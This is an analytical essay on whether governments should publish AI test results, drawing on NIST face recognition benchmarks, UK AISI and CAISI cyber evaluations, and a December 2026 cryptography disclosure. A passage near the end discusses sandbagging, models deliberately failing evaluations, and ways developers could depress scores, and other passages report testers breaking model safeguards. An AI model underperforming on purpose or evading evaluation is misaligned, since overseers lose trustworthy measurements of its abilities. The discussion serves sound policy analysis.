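Face recognition already has the same problem on a smaller scale. Police forces buy the software, and people it wrongly identifies may go to jail. According to the Federation of American Scientists, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to face recognition errors by March 2026. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he did not commit, after software matched him to a blurred picture of a man in a hood. The police had also steered the victim towards identifying him, so better software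 would have removed only part of the problem.

NIST's figures are consistent with the argument about customers but don't prove it. A missed match annoys the buyer, whose gates jam or whose search finds nobody, and vendors have cut missed matches several-fold. A false match more often harms a stranger, and vendors have made inconsistent progress in spreading those errors fairly between groups. The second problem may be harder to solve, but three companies reduced every gap the federation measured, so progress was possible.

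### Voters and legislators

People who never buy an AI product can still vote, complain to a regulator or write to their representatives. This public accountability can work where market discipline fails, because it gives a say to all of a product's victims, not only its customers. It depends on people learning of the danger and being able to tell who is responsible, and on someone in office having the power and the will to act.

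Gender Shades remained part of political debate long after it was published. Buolamwini (2019) cited the audit and its follow-up in testimony to Congress. Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited the audit in letters to three federal agencies about face recognition. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, were among the cities that restricted or banned official use of the technology. In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not allow police use until there was a federal law.

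The audit was only part of the reason the companies acted in 2020. Civil liberties groups had been campaigning on surveillance for years, and nationwide protests against racism and police violence were under way at the time. The political results also differed from the technical ones. Customers and rivals might push a vendor to make its software more accurate, but cities and campaigners mostly wanted the police to stop using it. A regulator likewise barred Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using face recognition in its shops for five years after its system had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods.

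Legislators do not always need vendors' names. NIST could have used aliases and still shown that most algorithms make more errors on some groups, which is enough reason to consider rules for all algorithms. Names matter more when legislators want to know whether a particular company behaved responsibly. After an attack on a hospital, they would want to know whether the developer had received a warning about the weakness and how long it had waited to act. Under confidential reporting, the officials who know the answer may include those who decided not to press the developer to fix it.

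## What could publishing a dangerous-capability score give away?

Officials can argue against publishing what they know about a dangerous model because criminals would read the report too. How strong that argument is depends on what the report contains. Publishing a working attack on hospital software would help a criminal a great deal, while reporting that CAISI tested a model would help almost not at all.

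### Six layers of a test report

| What the report discloses | Who could misuse it | Who needs it | Whether the danger fades |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a test took place | Almost nobody, though a rival may learn that a launch is near | Buyers and legislators who want to know whether anyone checked the model | Yes, once the developer releases the model |
| A pass or fail | A thief looking for a model above the danger line | Hospitals, utilities and others deciding how fast to strengthen their defences | Yes, as other models cross the same line |
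| A score | A thief or criminal choosing between models | The same defenders, and researchers who track how fast models improve | Yes, as newer models overtake it |
| The test questions | A developer that wants to train its model for the test | Scientists checking that the test measures what it should | Mostly, once the tester replaces the questions |
| The method of getting the result | Someone who wants the same performance from the model | Other testers who want to repeat the work | Slowly, since a technique may also work on later models |
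| A working attack or unrepaired flaw | Anyone with a target | Whoever can repair it | After the repair, but only for people who install it |

A published score soon stops being useful to a thief. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4, which anyone can download, was about eight months behind the best American models. If that lag holds, a thief who waits less than a year can download a model roughly as capable as the one they would have stolen.

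Test questions can stay dangerous for longer. A question about a difficult step in handling a virus may teach the reader something even after the tester stops using it.

Flaws in downloadable models may never go away. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent within a business day because customers use it through OpenAI's own service. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so a trick that bypasses its safeguards will keep working on every old copy.

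A tester can publish its results without revealing the questions or methods behind them. In February 2024 UK AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years, but it did not publish the questions. It also reported that users had broken one model's safeguards immediately with basic techniques, and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, without naming the model or giving the wording that worked. These findings showed policymakers that safeguards were weak but gave criminals nothing beyond the fact that breaking them was worth trying, which many had probably guessed.

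### Does a score help an attacker choose a model?

Suppose five companies each have an unreleased model, and a foreign intelligence service has the means to steal one. Only one of these models can carry out a long attack on a computer network without help. If the service picked at random, it would have a one in five chance of stealing that model, but with a published ranking it would know which one to steal.

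The service may not need the ranking to learn which models are worth stealing, because developers announce similar findings themselves. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

But OpenAI chose when to announce the finding. It did so shortly before the release, along with a plan to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. A government that published the same finding three months earlier might have exposed the model before its developer had finished securing it. This is a good reason to wait until release, but not to withhold the score once attackers can try the model themselves.

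Defenders need some warning too. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter saying that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," they wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories also sell AI or security services, so a hospital manager with a tight budget might reasonably want a second opinion from a government tester.

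The manager does not need a full ranking for this. CAISI's finding that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks is more useful to a hospital than the average number of steps the model completed. The hospital would take much the same precautions whichever model was responsible, so it does not need the model's name either.

Safeguards scores are riskier in one respect, because criminals can't buy an unreleased model but can choose the product on sale that refuses least. A simple refusal rate gives them little, since they can compare refusals themselves by typing in a few requests. But a government tester with special access may find weaknesses that criminals would have missed, and a table of those weaknesses by product would save criminals considerable work.

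### A public test of weak defences

In 2023, NIST published a table of this kind for software that detects attempts to fool a face recognition camera, known as spoofing, such as holding up a photograph of someone else. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, reported on 82 algorithms from 45 developers. The test data included about 20,000 spoofing attempts of nine types and 21,000 pictures or videos of genuine users. One task was to catch people impersonating someone else, and the other was to catch people hiding their own identity.

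NIST named every developer and gave error rates for every algorithm. A fraudster who knew which company supplied a bank's software could look up how often that company's algorithm missed each type of attack, but not what most of the types were. NIST described three of them (photographs held up to the camera, flexible silicone masks, and ordinary protective face masks) and identified the other six only by number.

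The table shows results for impersonation in still pictures, with each algorithm set to flag 1% of genuine users by mistake.

| Attack | Best algorithm's miss rate | Tenth-best algorithm's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph held up to the camera | 0% | 0.8% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% |
| Type 7, not described | 1.2% | 42% |
| Type 1, not described | 7% | 47% |
| Type 4, not described | 13% | 59% |

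NIST had planned to describe none of the attacks, because it wanted developers to build software that worked against unfamiliar attacks rather than tune it to the ones in the test. After seeing the results, it decided to describe the types that several developers could detect well and to withhold details of those that still got past most of the software.

NIST's secrecy offers only modest protection. All nine attacks appear in public documents, so a determined fraudster could find them and try each one. NIST withheld only the link between each attack and its number. This took almost no effort and adds some trial and error for the fraudster.

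NIST's rule also let some awkward information through. NIST described silicone masks because several developers could detect them in the impersonation task. But in the other task, where the wearer only wants to avoid recognition, the best of 27 algorithms missed 5% of the masks and the tenth-best missed 68%. Readers could therefore see which named products often missed an attack that the report described. The danger was smaller than it might appear from those numbers, because the algorithms were prototypes working from pictures alone, while a real checkpoint may also use a depth-sensing camera or a guard.

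The missing descriptions make the results less useful to buyers. Aware (2023) advertised the results as showing that it was a leader in detecting spoofs. Its first places on still pictures were for Type 4, where its software had to flag 20% of genuine users to catch 99% of impersonators. A bank can't tell from the report whether Type 4 is a common trick or a rare one, so it can't judge how much those first places matter.

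The report still gave defenders, such as banks, two findings they can act on without knowing what Type 4 is. Ngan said that some algorithms caught two or three types of attack "but none caught them all", according to Biometric Update's *NIST unmasks results of presentation attack detection and image defect software testing*. NIST also found that combining the scores of four good algorithms beat the best single algorithm in every impersonation category.

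CAISI could report on jailbreaks in the same way. It could name each model, number the jailbreaks, and describe only those that most developers had learned to block.

### Training for the test

NIST's worry about tuning is also UK AISI's main stated reason for keeping its methods confidential. UK AISI's policy also restricts the release of proprietary, sensitive or national security information, and the institute says it can't publish all of its research objectives.

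This is in tension with the institute's founding purpose. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said that governments had a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations", and that only governments could run tests related to national security, since these require "very sensitive knowledge". People who can't see how a tester reached its result have to trust it, but a tester can make honest mistakes, such as setting questions that are too easy or grading answers wrongly.

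UK AISI has disclosed more than its policy suggests. AISI (2024) said in a May update that it had recorded whether a model complied with harmful requests, whether its answers were correct, and whether it completed tasks. An AI model did some of the grading, and where necessary staff compared its marks with those of human graders on a sample. These details would not help a developer train for the test, but they let an outside statistician ask how often the human and automatic graders disagreed.

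A tester can therefore usually publish its scoring rules safely, and NIST's new AITE ranking shows why it should. Readers needed the published formulas to work out that the first model did worse on two tasks than a program that ignores the images.

Instructions for getting the best performance out of a model are harder to release, and better AI may make them harder still. Even if a tester describes a dangerous tool only in general terms and keeps the code private, a capable coding model might be able to write the code from the description. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of whether leading coding agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited information. If agents can do this reliably, keeping the code private will offer little protection once the method is published.

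### The December 2026 cryptography announcement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This was not a government test, but the companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

They disclosed that the weaknesses exist, that they lie in the underlying mathematics, and that they pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said that NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers, are unaffected. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. (The dates might have helped a rival judge how advanced a model needs to be to find the same thing.)

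Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December weaknesses did concern systems in use, and an overnight update can't fix them because websites, banks and software makers have to move to different algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

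#### How the secret began to leak

Three days before the companies' statement, the US government warned of a problem, though federal agencies said the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods and listed older methods to find and remove.

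The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read that list within hours and noticed, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), that it singled out the smaller elliptic curves, which many websites use to set up secure connections. The NSA still accepted RSA, an older method, as a temporary measure. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. By 6 December neither the companies nor the government had identified the algorithms, so his conclusion is unconfirmed. If he is right, the government kept the algorithms' identity secret for less than a day after issuing its advice.

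It is hard to see how the NSA could have avoided this. Engineers need to know what to replace, and telling them reveals what is weak. The agency could have hidden the weak algorithm in a longer list, but engineers would then have spent time on safe systems.

Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, gave broader advice. In a post quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, he said he had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. An engineer who followed Valsorda might switch to RSA as a stopgap, which Prince's advice ruled out, and naming the algorithm would have settled which advice to follow.

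#### What the silence cost

People guessed at what they hadn't been told. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described an "information vacuum" in which some people online feared that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that the week's conflicting warnings rattled markets. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low (Constantin, 2026, *Prince*). Secrecy may not have caused the fall, since investors might have sold even faster if the government had confirmed that elliptic curves were broken.

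Even a vague warning may have prompted some people to act. Hours after the government's announcement, someone moved 50 bitcoins from each of four wallets, inactive since Bitcoin's first year, into more secure formats.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticised how officials handled the matter. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, issued a single statement late on 3 December. It named no algorithms, and NIST did not link to it from its home page. Soghoian understood that the experts who knew the details, and so could best correct the rumours, had sworn to keep them secret and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke.

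Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, argued that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, because a mathematical advance does not necessarily break a product and early reports can make it sound as if it does. This is a strong argument for checking a finding before announcing it, but it is weaker once a government has announced that some unnamed cryptography is vulnerable, because rumours then start whether or not the experts are ready.

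Most people did not need the missing details. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) advised ordinary users to keep their software up to date. Engineers who choose algorithms needed the algorithm's name but could do their work without knowing the method of attack.

#### Checking a secret result

Outsiders can't yet confirm that the threat is as limited as the companies say. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that when a complete attack runs in a few hours, anyone can check it by running the code. An attack that merely speeds up a very long calculation is harder to check. A computer can verify a mathematical proof, but an expert still has to check that it proves the right statement.

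If an outsider published a new public key, the companies could demonstrate a complete attack by replying with the matching private key, without revealing how the attack works. This would reveal which algorithm the attack breaks, and it would work only if the companies had enough computing power to run the attack. A confidential check by a second government is more cautious. British officials have confirmed that the discovery exists and said there is no immediate threat. That is better than relying on the companies alone, though the public has to trust another set of officials.

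#### Messages that attackers have already copied

The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. A medical record copied in 2026 will keep its old encryption even after the hospital changes systems, so publishing the attack would still put that copy at risk.

This is a reason to keep the method secret for longer than a software flaw, but also to warn people sooner, because more messages are copied with every month of delay. A government can't do both if it treats the whole finding as a single secret.

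The method may not stay secret. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and they point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Keeping the method private gives defenders a head start of unknown length.

### Withholding some layers and not others

NIST, UK AISI and the two companies all published part of what they knew. The June 2026 halt to CAISI's reports on American models was more restrictive. In its public comment on the halt, the White House gave no example of a published score that had helped an attacker.

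The cases support keeping a working attack private until the people at risk have had time to fix the flaw it exploits, and keeping test questions private while they are in use. They do little to support hiding that a test took place, how the tester scored it, or the broad score of a model already on sale.

Deciding when to publish a score is harder for an unreleased model. Waiting until release would protect the developer while it improves its security, but some models are never released. The models that found the cryptographic weaknesses were unreleased, and if their scores were held until release, the public might never learn what they could do. A government could instead set a deadline, as security researchers do when they report flaws. The deadline could be six months after the test, for example, and officials could be required to give a reason for extending it. Anthropic and OpenAI have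 given no date for publishing their methods.

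## When does a public score become an advertisement?

Companies also use published scores to sell their products. Face recognition vendors have done this for years, and they can do it without saying anything false.

### First places in face recognition

On 13 August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in NIST's 1:N search test. SecurityWorldMarket reported that the company claimed first place in most scenarios, including every type of mugshot search. One of those searches covered 12 million people. IDEMIA also said it had cut its errors on visa photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

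Few vendors can claim that much, so others compare themselves with fewer competitors. In September 2025 ROC (2025) called itself the "#1 Western Vendor" for investigative searches. Six months earlier, it had claimed first place for law enforcement, border security and travel. But even among Western vendors, ROC had come second on average error across all the benchmarks, according to Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post ‘best in the West’ accuracy*. Another company promoted the third-highest score by a Western firm in two categories, according to Biometric Update's *Trueface among Western facial recognition accuracy leaders*.

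Keyless, a British company, said it had beaten all its direct competitors in the category most relevant to businesses that check people's identities. This claim left out other vendors and other categories. The company's places in the 1:1 test ranged from the top 50 down to 85th, according to Biometric Update's *Keyless debuts on NIST biometric face verification evaluation*.

NIST reports results in many categories, and different companies lead them, so several companies could truthfully announce a first place from the same round. In one 2023 round, Idemia led the search of 12 million mugshots, CloudWalk led four other categories, SenseTime led two and NEC led one, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*.

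Luck can produce a first place too. Suppose ten equally good vendors compete in eight categories and chance decides each winner. A vendor's probability of winning at least one category is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If five of the ten are Western, the probability that a given one of them is the top Western vendor in at least one category is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. The real probabilities are lower, because software that does well on one kind of mugshot tends to do well on another.

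A narrow claim can still help a buyer. An American police force that refuses to buy Chinese software has good reason to ask which of the remaining products is best.

NIST's mandatory no-endorsement sentence bars a company from claiming the government's approval, but the company can still advertise only the category in which it came first. NIST's speech tests had a stricter rule that banned entrants from claiming to have won.

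NIST publishes every vendor's results by name, which is the better protection. This allowed Biometric Update to report Keyless's 85th place in the same article as the company's claim to have beaten its rivals. Under confidential reporting, a company free to quote its own result could pick its best category in the same way, and nobody outside government could look up the other results.

### How UK AISI came to name models

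UK AISI's first published scores were almost useless for advertising. In May 2024 it published results for five language models already in public use, under the code names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of a set of short computing tasks, while Green completed fewer than 10%. AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model. That month, AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) said it had tested a frontier model before release, but did not name the model.

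AISI did not move steadily from aliases to names. According to its blog, in late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and both tests were published under the products' names.

A year later, AISI went back to withholding names. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 systems. Many of the charts track the best score so far by any model, and a comparison of two products' safeguards labels the products Model A and Model B. The report's stated purpose is to show trends, not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

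Before this report, the institute had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025) said that the new report should "cut through hype and misinformation". Anonymised trend lines partly serve that purpose. They let a minister see how fast AI is improving without giving any company a first place to advertise, but they can't settle an argument about a particular product, such as the one that arose four months after the report.

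### The scores for Mythos and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave roughly 50 companies access and started Project Glasswing, a scheme worth more than $100 million in which partners used the model to find and fix security flaws in important software.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* soon gave the public an outside measurement. On expert-level tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that Kimi K3 later attempted. Mythos finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Opus 4.6, averaged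 16.

A few weeks later the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and published a comparison. The table's figures come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

| Model | Developer | Success on expert tasks | Network attacks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% | None reported |
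| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% | None reported |

OpenAI could advertise first place on the expert tasks and Anthropic first place on the network attack, but neither lead means much. The Decoder noted that the gap between the top two on expert tasks was within the margin of error.

All four percentages match a whole number of successes in 105 attempts (75, 72, 55 and 51), which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts at each. If the institute ran the test that way, GPT-5.5 beat the second-place model by three successes. Each of the top two scores would have a standard error of about 4.5 points if every attempt were independent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. GPT-5.5's 19-point lead over GPT-5.4 is much harder to attribute to chance.

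Mythos's drop from 73% in the first post to 68.6% in the second is also about one standard error. Ordinary variation between runs or a change in the tasks could explain it.

Ten attempts at the network attack provide even less information. A model with a true success rate of one in four would succeed in two or fewer of ten attempts about 53% of the time and in three or more about 47%, so two equally good models could easily score two and three.

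The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones, because no staff were trying to stop the intruder and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. Neither model could finish a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which represents an attack on an industrial plant.

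#### The May retest

The tie ended in May, when the institute published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three successes in ten for GPT-5.5 on the corporate attack, up from two in the earlier comparison. It also warned readers not to treat any single benchmark result as a precise measure.

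Two versions of Mythos had the same public name, which confused the debate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some early comparisons used an internal version that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one in April. People who cited those comparisons to say that GPT-5.5 had caught up were right only about the internal version.

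NIST avoids this problem in face recognition by publishing a version number with each score. A tester of frontier AI models could do the same and also state whether customers have the version it tested.

UK AISI continued to name models. In July it compared two Chinese models that anyone can download with earlier American ones, and found the Chinese models four to seven months behind. But NIST reported that UK AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI, in the same month, averaged the leading American models together. The institute seems to decide case by case whether to name models.

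### Two readings of the same table

The highest score on a hacking test marks both the most dangerous model and the strongest product for a security firm.

In the July comparison, one full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Those figures help officials judge how cheaply a criminal could run repeated attacks. DeepSeek could also use them in advertising, provided it left out that V4-Pro got less far than the other two models.

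Journalists interpreted the institute's first post on Mythos differently. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* treated it as a warning. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, said it was too early to judge the "much-hyped" model because the test could not show whether it threatened well-defended systems. Both articles fairly represented parts of the post, and a company could quote whichever one suited it.

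### The charge of "fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", meaning that it made its product more desirable by telling people it was too dangerous for general sale. Other critics called the restrictions on Mythos overblown or a publicity move, and some suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers.

Anthropic argued that the danger was real and that defenders needed a head start. Logan Graham, who leads its testing of attacks for Project Glasswing, said that partners had found many thousands of serious flaws within weeks. He denied that the aim was to promote one model. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* quotes him as saying, "Within a year, Mythos will probably look quite dumb." He meant that other companies would soon have equally strong models and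 might release them with fewer precautions.

Altman's company, OpenAI, competes with Anthropic, so his opinion of Anthropic's motives is weak evidence. OpenAI's own announcement about Astra's "critical" hacking ability invites the same suspicion.

Evaluators can use tests to check a company's claims, but not its motives. The comparison with GPT-5.5 tested the claim that Mythos was unmatched. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out that OpenAI's model was generally available. If a similar model was already on sale, either Anthropic's restrictions looked less necessary or OpenAI's release looked less careful. The scores support either conclusion, and choosing between them depends on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how much harm followed.

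Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in June and found that Anthropic's claims were only partly proven. It separated the ability to find a flaw in software from the ability to build a working attack on a known flaw. To measure the second ability, it combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that the April version of Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

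The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did much better than earlier tools.

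The security company XBOW also had good and bad news for Anthropic. It called Mythos a major advance, but said that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. XBOW's chart shows how presentation can flatter a leader. It plots the odds of finding a flaw, roughly 11 for Mythos and 7.5 for GPT-5.5, which makes Mythos's bar almost half as tall again. Converted to success rates, the figures are about 92% and 88%. (The larger-looking gap isn't meaningless, since Mythos would miss about 30% fewer flaws.)

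Given these results, "hype" is a poor description of Anthropic's claims about building attacks, but it is reasonable to suspect hype in its claims about finding flaws. Outsiders could judge this only because the testers named the models. If UK AISI had reported that Model A and Model B were level, Schneier could not have compared the result with what either company told its customers.

### When a government does the advertising

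A minister can also use a score as an advertisement. After CAISI published its first comparison of DeepSeek with American models, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, shared the results on X and thanked President Trump for his AI Action Plan. He said DeepSeek's weaknesses showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). A letter published by the Office of Senator Budd later praised CAISI for its leading role in publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones.

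CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, which promotes American technology, so a foreign buyer could reasonably worry about which comparisons the department chooses to publish. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and CAISI's cost comparisons have sometimes favoured DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released a newer model in the same week as Lutnick's post, so his claim that the company lagged far behind was based on its older models.

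### When a low score is worth more

A developer can advertise a high hacking score, but regulation can give it a reason to want a low one. Restrictions like those on Mythos and Fable 5 in June 2026, or a wait of up to 30 days for crossing the secret threshold, can outweigh the benefit of ranking first.

Suppose a government restricted any model that finished the simulated network attack in at least five of ten attempts. The first version of Mythos that UK AISI tested, with three successes, would escape the restriction. The newer version, with six, would not. A developer that had both would do better to give the testers the older one. (Anthropic gave UK AISI the newer version too, and there is no sign that it was trying to lower its score.)

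A developer has several other ways to depress a result:

- It could leave some safeguards on, so that the model refuses part of the test.
- It could limit how much text the model may produce. UK AISI found that the leading models were still improving when they reached its limit of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write.
- It could keep quiet about the tools and instructions that bring out the model's best work. In one UK AISI experiment, better tools and instructions raised a leading model's score by nearly ten percentage points.

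A vendor could also instruct or train its model to fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* confirmed that models can do this subtly when told to. The institute's methods for detecting sandbagging became less accurate when a larger model worked on a more complex task, partly because deliberate failures look like genuine mistakes. By December 2025, the institute had not caught a model sandbagging unprompted during its tests.

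Confidential reporting removes the reward for a high score, since developers can't easily advertise a result that is hidden from the public. If high scores can lead to restrictions, developers are left with an incentive only to score low, because the officials who impose those restrictions still see the results.

Publishing scores slightly discourages developers from understating what their models can do. A company that tells customers its model is the best programmer on the market would have to explain a low public score for breaking software, since the two skills overlap. Rivals and outside researchers could also run similar tests and notice that the government's figure was too low. But if officials announce the threshold, the most attractive result for a developer is a score just below it, which looks impressive without triggering any action.

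### Choosing what to submit

Developers can also change a score by choosing which versions to enter. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that the site had let a few large companies test many versions privately and publish only the results they wanted. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

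If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by luck, the best score will on average be about two standard errors too high. The estimated standard error for UK AISI's expert tasks is 4.5 points, so the best score there would be about nine points too high, three times GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos. Publishing only the best of 27 scores can therefore make an ordinary model appear to lead.

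Developers can also use repeat testing to get a lower score when a high one would bring restrictions. Under a hypothetical rule that restricts any model with five or more successes in ten attempts, a model that succeeds half the time has a 38% chance of scoring four or fewer and avoiding restriction. If the developer can request a second test and keep the lower score, that chance rises to 61%.

NIST's face recognition testing makes this kind of selection slow and visible, because developers must wait four months between entries and cannot withdraw software once NIST has it. Voluntary tests of frontier models have no such public rules. A government could get much of the same protection by listing every version it tested for each developer, with the date, even if it withheld the scores. Readers would then know whether a published result was the only one or the best of 27. The tester could also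 repeat the test after release on the version customers receive.

### Ranking safeguards instead

A government could avoid advertising dangerous abilities by ranking models on something it wants companies to boast about. If it published how well each model's safeguards resist attack, a developer could rank first only by making its model harder to misuse.

UK AISI's results offer some support for this idea. In tests of 2024 and 2025 models, its experts needed ten minutes to defeat one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat those of another released six months later. The institute found almost no relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation). The strength of safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put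 in. A public ranking of safeguards could therefore reward a decision that any developer can make, whereas a ranking of hacking ability mainly rewards the company with the strongest model.

But vendors could advertise selectively here too. UK AISI found that the same model might be well protected against requests about biological weapons and poorly protected against others. A company could call itself first for safeguards based on one category, just as ROC and Keyless chose which categories to advertise. It could also rank first by making its model refuse harmless questions.

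A safeguards score alone is a poor measure of danger, because a weak model may be harmless even with poor safeguards, while a model that can take over a company's network needs very good ones. Testers could publish capability only in broad bands and compare safeguards among models in the same band. Companies could then no longer advertise a lead of three attempts on a hacking test, though they might still advertise that their model had reached the top band.

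Models that anyone can download need separate treatment because users can remove their safeguards, so even a good safety score would mean less. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported on an evaluation that found GLM-5.2, one such model, only a few months behind the leading American models on capability but far behind on safety.

The largest risk is that customers will read first place as a guarantee. UK AISI says that its work provides no assurance that a model is safe, but a vendor can easily leave that disclaimer out of an advertisement. By December 2025, UK AISI's testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tried. A ranking should therefore list how many hours each attack took, so that buyers can see whether the top model's safeguards took an afternoon or a week to break.

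## Would developers take part if their results were published?

Most government tests of AI are voluntary, so a developer that dislikes public scores can stay away. Officials can therefore argue for confidentiality on the grounds that a private test of every leading model may be more useful than a public ranking that leaves out the most important ones. Face recognition companies, however, have mostly taken part even when their scores are published.

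### Why face recognition companies enter

More than 300 developers had submitted 1,014 algorithms to NIST when the education company DeepLearning.AI published its news item *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?* The developers took part knowing that NIST would publish their scores by name.

Entry is free, so a small company risks little more than its engineers' time, and a good result can build its reputation. Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* reports that in one update Viante.AI, a fairly new entrant from Dubai, reached the top five in several categories of the 1:1 test. Few airports outside the region would have had a reason to consider the company before. A poor result does little harm to a start-up, since one that ranks 200th is about as little known as it was when it entered.

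Ever AI, an American start-up that later became Paravision, came seventh in one round of NIST's facial recognition tests and advertised its place among Western companies. It then reported "a pretty steady stream of customers", according to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but some buyers ask for NIST results. The State Department chose IDEMIA to screen passport applications, citing its accuracy in NIST's tests compared with other suppliers that were not Russian or Chinese.

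A high rank doesn't guarantee a sale. Six Russian and Chinese companies led the 1:1 test at the time, and they had little hope of American government contracts. They entered anyway, presumably because a ranking by the US government impresses buyers elsewhere.

### Amazon's absence

NIST tested algorithms from nearly 100 developers for its December 2019 report on demographic differences. Amazon, which was then selling its Rekognition software to police forces, was not among them.

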